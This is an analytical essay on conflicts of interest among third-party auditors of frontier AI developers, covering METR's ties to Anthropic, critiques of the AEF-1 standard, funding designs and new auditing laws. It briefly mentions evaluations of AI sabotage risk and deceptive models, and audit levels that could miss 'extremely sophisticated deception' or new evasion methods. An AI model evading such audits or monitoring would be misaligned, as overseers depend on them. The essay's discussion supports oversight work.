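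They give two reasons for the exception. Experts are scarce, so a ban on anyone with shares might leave too few qualified auditors, and employees who leave a private company often can't sell their shares quickly. The second reason will weaken if the big developers list on a stock exchange, because former staff could then sell.

The exception could also let a subcontractor with a financial interest determine an audit's findings. Suppose a former engineer with $2 million of a developer's shares examines its monitoring system, while a lead auditor with no shares signs the report. If the lead can't follow the technical details, the findings will depend on the engineer's judgement. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor, and suggest that requiring the lead to sign the findings might help. Apollo's stricter rule removes anyone with a financial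 interest in a company from that company's evaluation, whether or not they lead it.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client for a large share of their income. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15%. An AI auditor that earned $5 million from each of five frontier developers, and nothing else, would get 20% of its income from each. To reduce each share to 10%, it would need another $25 million from other work. To reduce each to 15%, it would need about $8.3 million. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. An auditor could stay under the limit by selling other services, but consulting for AI companies would create a new conflict of interest.

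Staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and Epoch helped write these recommendations, as did several former OpenAI employees. They know the practical difficulties, but they were also proposing rules for their own colleagues. Their case for an exception may be right, though someone outside the field should probably decide how wide the exception is.

### Reviewing a policy you helped to invent

METR, which reviews developers' safety policies, says on its website that it prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable. It says that many developers have since adopted policies based on this approach. Anthropic published the first major policy of this kind in September 2023 and thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for its help.

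Under such a policy, a developer names a dangerous capability, such as automating its own research, and promises stronger safeguards once its models have it. METR now examines whether Anthropic's models have reached thresholds of this kind. METR's staff understand the purpose of the thresholds unusually well, and they may be stricter with a developer that ignores them than someone less familiar with them would be. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models might already have passed an early-warning threshold, which is consistent with this.

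METR is in a weaker position to judge whether these safety policies work than whether a company has followed its own. If developers keep moving their thresholds as models approach them, the right conclusion might be that the policies don't restrain anyone. That conclusion would count against METR's own early work, whereas a finding that one company broke its policy would not. Unlike Arthur Andersen, METR takes no money from the companies it advises, but people can be attached to an idea without being paid for it. METR could reasonably keep checking whether developers follow their policies, while someone who had no part in designing the policies judges whether they are any good.

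### What the conflict rules forbid

AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, prohibits developers from having organisational or financial control over their evaluators and prohibits payment that depends on the findings. It allows most other ties if evaluators disclose them, including financial dependence on the developer, a competitor's shares in the evaluator, and evaluation staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor. METR helped write the standard and is bound by it.

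METR's own policy is stricter about money, barring it from accepting payment for risk assessments or donations from developers' staff. METR aims to mitigate other conflicts of interest where possible and disclose those that remain. To decide whether a conflict matters, its staff write down the full details of the conflict and what the person who has it did on the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable person with no link to METR would trust the assessment materially less if all this were public.

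This is a good test of independence in appearance, and it is more demanding than asking staff whether they feel biased. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine how an outsider would react. In the E-Settle experiment, agents badly underestimated how much their role had affected their judgement, and they might have been just as bad at predicting a stranger's reaction. METR could avoid guessing by showing an assessment to a few hundred members of the public, telling a random half about the conflict, and comparing how much the two groups trusted it.

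### Bak-Coleman's objections to the standard

The most detailed criticism of these rules comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, who published two essays about the AI Evaluator Forum. In the second, on 3 December, he identified five gaps in AEF-1.

One question on AEF-1's checklist is whether staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or a competitor. A person who left last month, recently finished a consulting job or is considering a job offer can truthfully answer no, as METR's evaluator did while in talks with Anthropic. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

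Bak-Coleman gives two more examples. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI and persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o's behaviour on mental health. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't list his former job.

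Bak-Coleman is right that no specific question in AEF-1 would catch such ties, but AEF-1 also has a general requirement that evaluators clearly disclose any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. Job talks plainly qualify, and METR did disclose them. However, the general requirement leaves evaluators to decide what is relevant, and METR apparently judged a job offer relevant but not a recent job. Adding a question about the past four years would take almost no effort.

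Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 prohibits the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't prohibit the developer's competitors from doing so. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator of Anthropic's models without breaking that rule, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. His example is Goodfire, which took money from Anthropic in April 2025 and became an assessor of OpenAI in November 2026.

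The gap is real, but Goodfire is a weak example of it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over the company. Any bias from Anthropic's investment would probably be against OpenAI, so readers could be more confident in a favourable finding about OpenAI and more cautious about a harsh one. American heart associations have a rule that might suit such cases. Panel members with ties to a rival product may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

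The third gap concerns family, friends and colleagues. AEF-1 addresses shares that an evaluator's spouse, partner or dependant owns directly. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of a founder who gives his shares in a developer to his sister and then evaluates the company, and points out that no checklist question would reveal this. Here too the general requirement should apply, but friendships are harder to define than shares, and people may reasonably disagree about which friendships to report.

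Another critic, Gyges (2026), argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's friendships alone should disqualify it from evaluating Anthropic. Under the rules for accountants, Gyges argues, METR would probably have to withdraw, since an accountant who had lived with or dated someone under audit would normally have a conflict. However, accounting rules usually exclude the individuals with the tie, not the whole firm. METR discloses its staff's social ties in general terms, but readers would learn more if it said whether the people with those ties worked on a particular assessment.

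Bak-Coleman's fourth and strongest objection is that AEF-1 can't deal with the pressure on evaluators to protect their future access. The best reply for the evaluators is that no disclosure standard could, because evaluators can't give themselves a right to return.

### Donors who own part of the industry

The last gap is that evaluators needn't disclose whether their donors own shares in AI companies. This was also a main theme of Bak-Coleman's first essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 28 November. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that those charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight,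 another of the forum's twelve members, has worked for OpenAI and for a charity that funds AI safety.

METR acknowledges support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, both of which are funded by Anthropic investors. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy is Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round, as did Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. METR's list of supporters doesn't show which donors still own shares in developers.

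A more specific accusation, from the writer Kevin Bass, spread widely in September. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund the Good Ventures Foundation and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim unverified. Moskovitz confirmed that his foundation holds Anthropic shares and said they bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive replied that the shares hadn't gone to his organisation. METR's published list of donors names neither organisation, but the list is incomplete, so their alleged support for METR remains unproven.

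Moskovitz's reply doesn't settle the matter, because a foundation can have a financial interest even if its founder doesn't. Forbes estimated that the donated stake might be as much as 0.8% of Anthropic, worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation. If a harsh report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, the foundation would have about $77 million less to give away, more than the $71 million that METR had announced. But such a donor might not want leniency. People often fund AI safety groups because they think AI might be catastrophic, and they may value an accurate warning more than the money.

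Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil or tobacco investors had funded charities that set up the industry's evaluators. The comparison is a fair test of how the funding looks, and most people would be suspicious. It's less helpful for predicting the direction of any bias, because tobacco companies paid for research to reassure the public, whereas many of these donors and evaluators have spent years warning about AI.

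A shared outlook may therefore affect which risks evaluators examine more than how they judge each one. If most of them came to the field through the same concern about losing control of AI, they may test thoroughly for deception and much less for harm to users who become dependent on a chatbot. Twelve organisations with similar donors and ideas also provide less of a check on one another than unconnected ones would. Bak-Coleman names the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, as one exception.

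### Which ties are most worrying

An evaluator's dependence on a developer for future access is the tie most like those that did harm elsewhere, because a frontier developer can dismiss an evaluator as easily as a New York driver can change garages.

The prospect of a job with the developer may also threaten an evaluator's independence. Studies of auditors who joined their clients did not examine job talks during an audit, but there is little reason to think such talks would tempt auditors less. Shares in the company under review are a clear financial interest, and accountants have long had to avoid holding them.

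The evidence on friendship is weaker, since the effect among returning factory inspectors was small and may have had another cause. The closest evidence on donors with shares is the study of passive smoking reviews, but review authors with tobacco ties had dealt with the industry directly, while METR's link through its donors is indirect. Nobody has measured whether evaluators who share a community with developers reach milder conclusions.

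### What would show that findings are biased

None of these ties shows that an evaluator has reported a false or softened result, and METR has criticized Anthropic's work. Bass described METR's reviews as curiously positive, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, was indeed fairly mild. It found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. But in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a survey Anthropic relied on was of little use for judging the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

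These criticisms show that METR's ties don't stop it from criticising Anthropic, but its findings could still be biased, since an evaluator with no ties might have been harsher. Testing for bias requires comparing METR's judgements with those of people without the same ties.

The most direct way to test whether an evaluator's ties to developers affect its ratings would be to have outsiders rate the same evidence. The evaluator could give its transcripts, with the developer's name removed, to engineers who have never worked for a developer and don't expect to. If the evaluator consistently rated the same behaviour as less dangerous than the engineers did, its ties would be one plausible reason. Differences in expertise would be another, so it would also help to compare the ratings of evaluator staff who have shares or job prospects at the developer with those of colleagues who don't.

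METR has published both the original and revised versions of some reviews, so independent readers could also test whether the changes tend to favour the developer. Suppose they examined ten substantive changes and judged that nine favoured the developer. If changes were equally likely to go either way, at least nine would favour the developer only about 1% of the time. That still wouldn't prove undue pressure, because developers are more likely to point out errors that hurt them than errors that help them. The readers would also have to check whether each change was correct.

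If faults emerge more often in models that one evaluator cleared than in comparable models cleared by others, people should trust that evaluator less, whatever its policy on conflicts of interest. Gathering this evidence would take years because there are so few developers, and evaluators would have to keep records of what they examined and what they chose not to test.

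## Ways to choose, pay and supervise auditors of AI developers

Governments and developers will have to choose rules for AI auditors long before anyone can measure how biased AI audits are. The five main designs differ in who appoints the auditor, who pays, and who checks the auditor's work.

### Developers hire their own auditors, with safeguards

Developers already choose their own assessors. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Forum's members bring in outside assessors when they expect the tests to be most informative, and these assessments supplement developers' internal checks.

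Brundage and colleagues would let developers remain the auditors' clients for now, but under rules that get stricter the more certainty an audit is meant to provide. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Independence terms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks, taking much of what the developer says on trust | Any deliberate concealment | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000–$600,000 |
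| AAL-2 | Spend months on several systems and the company's practices, and repeat some of its tests | Hidden training runs and skilled fraud | Accreditation, cooling-off periods, limits on income from one client | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Work at the company for years, with authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception | Someone other than the developer pays, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports | Several million dollars a year |
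| AAL-4 | Verify continuously in several separately chosen teams, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Government involvement, probably | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They don't think the two higher levels are feasible yet, and under both recommended levels the developer could choose and pay its auditor. They aren't satisfied with this and want progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but they don't recommend a particular one because there is so little evidence.

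At AAL-1 the auditor takes the most on trust, so readers of its report depend heavily on how sceptical it was about things it couldn't check. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would therefore be at least as useful there as at the higher levels, yet Brundage and colleagues apply their lightest independence rules at AAL-1. They match the effort to the stakes, which is sensible for expensive work such as repeating a developer's tests, but a rule against owning the developer's shares costs very little.

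A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American audit firms, would check the auditors. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The evidence for this part of the design is fairly good, since auditors of company accounts became stricter where the PCAOB could inspect them. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts, which would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference"), so that the developer couldn't get a clean report by keeping the auditor out.

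The main weakness is that a developer could still replace an auditor it found too strict. An inspector who reads the files may catch an auditor who ignored the evidence, but probably not one who sincerely thinks the risks are low and got the job for that reason.

### A common fund chooses and pays

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper cites spending of $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million a year.

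An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor and reassign assessors after a set period with one company. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

If Brundage and colleagues' estimates are about right, even the smallest of these contributions would probably pay for an AAL-3 audit every year. A shortage of qualified people would limit a fund of this size well before money did.

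Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, auditors are assigned to developers and paid from a central fund, so developers neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. The best evidence for this design is the trial in Gujarat, which used the same arrangement. But the trial also included back-checks of the auditors' work, and the plan has no equivalent. The plan does include the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person has to approve the work.

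Developers would still control access, and their contributions would be voluntary. Suppose one developer pays $50 million and five others pay $10 million each. The largest contributor would then supply half the fund, so its threat to leave would be serious even though it doesn't choose any assessor. Operators of American nuclear plants can't make this threat, because their fees to the regulator are compulsory. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum should convene the founding members and provide the first money. This would get the fund started quickly, but the Forum is the developers' own organization, and the people who found an institution usually write its first rules. A compulsory levy, one of the options that Brundage and colleagues list, would avoid both problems but would require a law.

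### Licensed auditors compete for developers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI, describes the "regulatory markets" proposed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government would hold the regulators accountable for the results. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a similar system, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned his version into model legislation.

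Supporters of private regulators argue that officials understand frontier AI less well than the people who build it, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. They say private regulators would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to keep improving their standards.

Licensed auditors might compete on leniency. New York's licensed emissions-testing garages did so when they had more competitors nearby. The certifier for the breast-implant maker PIP was also officially authorised. The Institute for Law and AI raises the same objection to current proposals, because the developer would typically select and pay its own verifier.

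Hadfield's design deals with this by letting the government take away the licence of a regulator whose clients turn out to be unsafe. That works if the government can tell which clients are unsafe. Suppose a strict regulator and a lenient one each oversee three developers. Each of the strict regulator's clients has a 1% chance of a serious accident in any year, and each of the lenient one's has a 2% chance. The chance that a regulator's clients go ten years without a serious accident is 74% for the strict regulator and 55% for the lenient one. So the government will quite often see no difference between the two, even though the lenient regulator's clients are twice as dangerous. It could study near misses or re-examine some of the audits, but it would then need much of the expertise that the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

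Several legislatures have nevertheless taken up the idea, usually calling the private bodies independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five verification organisations. A certificate from one of these organisations would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

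### Insurers put their own money at risk

The Institute for Law and AI would rather make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses money, so it has a good reason to hire a strict auditor and accept unfavorable findings. The developer would still choose its insurer, and a lenient insurer might win business with low premiums, but it would bear the resulting losses. Brundage and colleagues also think this option deserves particular attention.

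There is an old precedent. Koivula and Tlaie recount that a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, and that more than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the inspection bodies known as TÜV. (TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP, belongs to the same tradition, but PIP was paying it a fee for a certificate, which is a quite different incentive.)

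Unlike boiler explosions, the worst AI failures have no clear limit on the damage they could do, and they are too rare for an insurer to learn what the risk costs. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and the developer's insurance policy pays out at most $1 billion. Finding and fixing the fault saves the public an average of $100 million a year but saves the insurer only $1 million, so the insurer has no financial reason to spend more than $1 million a year looking for it.

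Another problem, according to Koivula and Tlaie, is that AI risks are systemic and global, unlike car accidents. One fault could produce claims against many policies at once. They think insurance needs strong liability laws, since an insurer won't worry about harm that nobody can sue for. Insurers might also refuse to cover AI, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude it. Insurance looks much better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as a model leaking customers' data, than to catastrophes.

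### Public bodies do the work themselves

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare nine auditing regimes in other industries, including aircraft certification, company accounts, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They reason in three steps, from the conditions in an industry to the kind of auditing those conditions call for, and then to who should do each part.

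The central trade-off is between independence and capacity. In one scheme, a public body is the most independent auditor and can get legal powers and security clearances, but it hires slowly and tends to build up expertise only if the public cares about the risk. Auditors chosen by developers can expand quickly, but have a reason to be lenient so that they are chosen again. Auditors appointed by a public body fall in between, since they also want to be chosen again, but by a body that values good work.

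Stein and colleagues think independence should take priority when the possible harm is large or uncertain, when claims are expensive to verify and when the evidence is sensitive. Speed and flexibility matter more in a market with many companies. Frontier AI has few companies, so even a fairly inflexible auditor could handle the number of audits.

One proposal is for public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Under public oversight, private auditors could examine security and governance and run the tests that only require sending a model messages. Private firms have more experience of governance audits in other industries, but a developer's influence over its auditor could do the most damage in these audits, because they can involve criticising named managers and judging whether those managers took a warning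 seriously. It would be safer for a public body, rather than the developer, to appoint the private auditors.

Stein and colleagues also divide an audit into writing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In nuclear cybersecurity, plant staff help collect the evidence, but public bodies judge it. AI auditors could use developers' inside knowledge in the same way.

The study describes who audits what in other industries but, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't measure which arrangements work best. They assume that a regime is effective when it fits the conditions in its industry, so the finding that dangerous industries have more public auditing can't show that public auditing made them safer.

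Staffing is the main practical obstacle. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees for auditing. Brundage and colleagues think that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which shows that a government can recruit, but several governments recruiting at once would compete for the same people.

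A public body also answers to politicians, who may have reasons to be lenient with a developer. A government that sees AI as a race between countries may be as reluctant to delay domestic developers as the American regulator was to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

### The ties that each design leaves in place

| Design | Who appoints the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor? | Ties it cuts | Main weakness |
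|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires, with safeguards | The developer | The developer, up to AAL-2 | An accreditation body | Some financial and personal ties | The developer can replace a strict auditor |
| Common fund | The fund | Developers jointly | The fund | Most of money and selection | Developers control access and can stop paying |
| Licensed competitors | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The licensing authority | None completely | Competition may reward leniency |
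| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | Money, and selection of the auditor | The worst harms exceed the policy |
| Public bodies | The government | Taxpayers or a levy | Legislators, courts and inspectors general | Money and selection | Too few experts, and political pressure |

None of these designs by itself gives the auditor a right of access. A developer may refuse to admit an auditor from a fund, an insurer or even a government institute, and the UK institute has no more legal right to see a model than METR does. An insurer can respond by refusing to sell a policy, but that is a strong threat only if the law makes insurance compulsory. Auditors' dependence on developers for access therefore needs its own rule, whoever appoints and pays them. Friendships and future jobs also need their own rules, since an auditor on a government salary can still hope to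 work for a developer.

The designs can be combined because appointing, paying and checking auditors are separate jobs. A public body could draw auditors at random from an accredited list and pay them from a levy, while another body inspected their files. But a random draw requires enough accredited auditors.

### Six developers and eight auditors

Suppose a public body wants to assign an auditor by lot to each of six developers, A to F, from a pool of eight qualified auditors, numbered 1 to 8. Its rules disqualify an auditor that owns shares in the developer, recently worked there, or does other business with it. The ties below are invented. The largest developers, A and B, have the most because they have employed more people and bought more services. The last three columns show how many auditors would be eligible after each of three separate changes.

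| Developer | Auditors with shares | Recent employees | Other business | Eligible now | If past jobs didn't count | If auditors sold their shares | With four new auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 7, 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1, 2 | 3, 5 | 7, 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 7, 8 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 5 | – | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| E | – | 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
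| F | – | – | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Only auditor 6 can examine A, so A knows the result of the draw in advance, even though developers have more than four eligible auditors on average. If an audit is so much work that each auditor can take only one developer at a time, B must then have auditor 4, and the draw is random only for the four developers with the fewest ties, which may well matter least.

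Rotation makes this worse. If auditors had to leave after three years, as in Gujarat, A would have no auditor in the fourth. A could also get rid of auditor 6 sooner by creating a conflict of interest, for instance by buying an unrelated service from it. The rules would have to forbid auditors from accepting such offers. Otherwise, a large developer could disqualify its strictest auditors by giving them other business.

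Selling the shares is the cheapest remedy, and it leaves A with four eligible auditors. It also removes the financial tie, which a waiver would leave in place. However, shares in a private developer can't always be sold.

Ignoring auditors' recent jobs would leave three eligible to audit developer A. Brundage and colleagues suggest a narrower exception that would let recent employees work on an audit as subcontractors with a specific technical task, while someone else leads it. A former engineer at A could then tell the team where the monitoring records are without deciding what they mean. If the public body also made auditors sell their shares, six would be eligible to audit A.

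The body could allow a waiver only when a developer had fewer than three eligible auditors, and publish its reasons. Otherwise waivers could easily become routine, because it is always convenient to appoint an experienced auditor who has a tie. In this example, only A and B would qualify.

Training four new auditors with no ties helps every developer, and is the only one of these changes that reduces the shortage. With five eligible auditors and a three-year limit, developer A could go 15 years before rehiring one. But it takes a long time to train people to find faults in a frontier model, and if the developers do the training, the new auditors may start with some of the same loyalties as existing ones. Recruits from nuclear safety or aviation would have fewer ties to developers but more to learn about AI.

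The real situation may be worse, because auditors specialise. If only three of the eight auditors could test for biological risks, and auditor 6 wasn't one of them, nobody could examine that risk at A without a waiver.

### Illinois requires an audit

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers have all the bargaining power over evaluators, and that only laws requiring outside evaluations and specifying their extent would change this. Illinois has passed the first American law of this kind. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party for an annual audit from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* gives the threshold for a large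 developer as more than $500 million in annual revenue.

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes how the bill defines an auditor's independence. The auditor may share no financial interest with the developer apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. This seems to rule out shareholdings and consulting contracts, but it is less clear whether it would rule out an evaluator like METR, which gets free use of developers' models. The auditor must also be competent in frontier model safety.

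The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This rule would have mattered for Anthropic's public statement that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of its research, because the fuller figures were in the private version. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer complied and make recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). A summary and a redacted report must come out within 30 days, and the state's attorney general receives them, according to a guide from the technology supplier Carahsoft.

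According to the same guide, the penalty for breaking the law is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-2 audit would also cost about $1 million, so a developer that cared only about money would gain or lose little by skipping one audit.

The law makes the audit compulsory but lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. Once hired, the auditor has a legal right to demand documents, which removes some of the pressure over access, but it still depends on the developer to renew its contract the next year. The audit also mainly checks whether the developer followed its own published safety framework, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily while a safer one fails to meet its more demanding promises. Annual audits may also miss a model that the company trained, used internally and replaced between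 them.

Illinois's SB 315 does more than other states' laws for employees who report problems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must run an anonymous reporting process, send monthly updates to staff who use it, and give their directors quarterly summaries. This gives engineers who are afraid to raise a concern openly another way to report it, but the requirements don't cover what engineers may say to an auditor.

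### California regulates the auditors

California took a different approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, as saying "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." The laws regulate people who offer audits, but despite the article's headline, neither requires a developer to have one.

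*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates a voluntary official status for independent verification organisations. When deciding whether an organisation qualifies, a state agency must consider whether it reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control and whether its operations and management are independent of the developer. The developer may pay the organisation a fee at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. An organisation can lose its status for conflicts of interest. If it redacts its annual report to the state, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

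Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The agency had until January 2028 to publish its criteria, but an executive order Newsom signed on 18 September moved the deadline to 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether to place these verifiers inside frontier developers.

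Developers have one incentive to use the system. If someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq finds the phrase unclear but thinks courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. That also gives developers a reason to look for an auditor who will find nothing embarrassing. Verifiers must report their methods and any relevant changes in their funding every year, but the statute doesn't require them to report their findings. A developer could therefore hire several verifiers and mention only the best result, which is the shopping problem that economists studied in credit ratings.

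The final law omits two proposals from earlier versions of the bill. One version would have let developers earn protection from some lawsuits by meeting a private organisation's standards, according to the Institute for Law and AI. Another version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law to be on a public register. The executive order calls for the register to open in 2027. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. An auditor who breaks the rules can be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general.

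Mondaq describes further rules for auditors. They can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the developer in the previous 12 months. They must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would let inspectors check them later.

AB 1405 also forbids auditors from seeking or negotiating a job with the developer during an audit. This would have applied to the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic only if the work had been an audit of compliance with state law, which it probably wasn't. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit, but the final version lets them apply as soon as the audit ends. The prospect of a job can affect the report just as much as active talks, so dropping the ban removed much of the rule's value.

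### The European code and the White House accord

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to have independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, as Brundage and colleagues explain. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs and complies is presumed to be obeying the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. NPR describes outside evaluation in Europe as a recommendation, which is fair for developers as a whole, but those that sign the code commit to it.

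The code sets no fines, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, far more than the Illinois penalties.

The exception for developers who can't find a qualified assessor is understandable, because nobody should have to hire an incompetent one, but it conflicts with strict rules on independence. In the example above, developer A has one eligible auditor. If that auditor were busy, A could truthfully say that it had found nobody. Every extra ground for disqualifying auditors makes the exception easier to claim. A regulator could keep its own list of available auditors, so that the developer doesn't judge whether it searched hard enough.

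The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws because it is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, and NPR reports that it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. In effect, each company decides whether it has kept the pledge, and OpenAI has already presented its November agreements as fulfilling it. The accord may still have some value, because a company that made a public promise to the president will find it awkward to have no outside assessor.

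### When developers support the rules

OpenAI supported both California laws and urged Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills, arguing that California was setting up its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still being developed.

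The charitable reading is that careful developers benefit from credible audits. If customers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, a company that spends months on testing loses business to one that doesn't. Strict auditing of all developers would solve this problem, but no developer can bring that about alone. OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules fits this reading, since the rules would bind OpenAI as well as its rivals.

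A skeptic would say that developers support rules that demand little of them and might head off stricter ones. SB 813 requires nothing of OpenAI, lets it pick and pay a verifier if it wants one, and may help it in court. The law also requires the groups advising the state on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. Developers would have much the same reasons to like the accord, which their executives signed.

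Both readings could be true, and we can't tell from developers' support for these rules which is closer to the truth, because even a purely selfish developer would have little reason to oppose them. Developers' response to a bill that took away their choice of auditor would be more revealing, but none of these laws does that. Anthropic has said that pooled or government money should eventually pay for its evaluators, which would give up some of its influence, but a developer can stop paying its auditor and still insist on choosing it.
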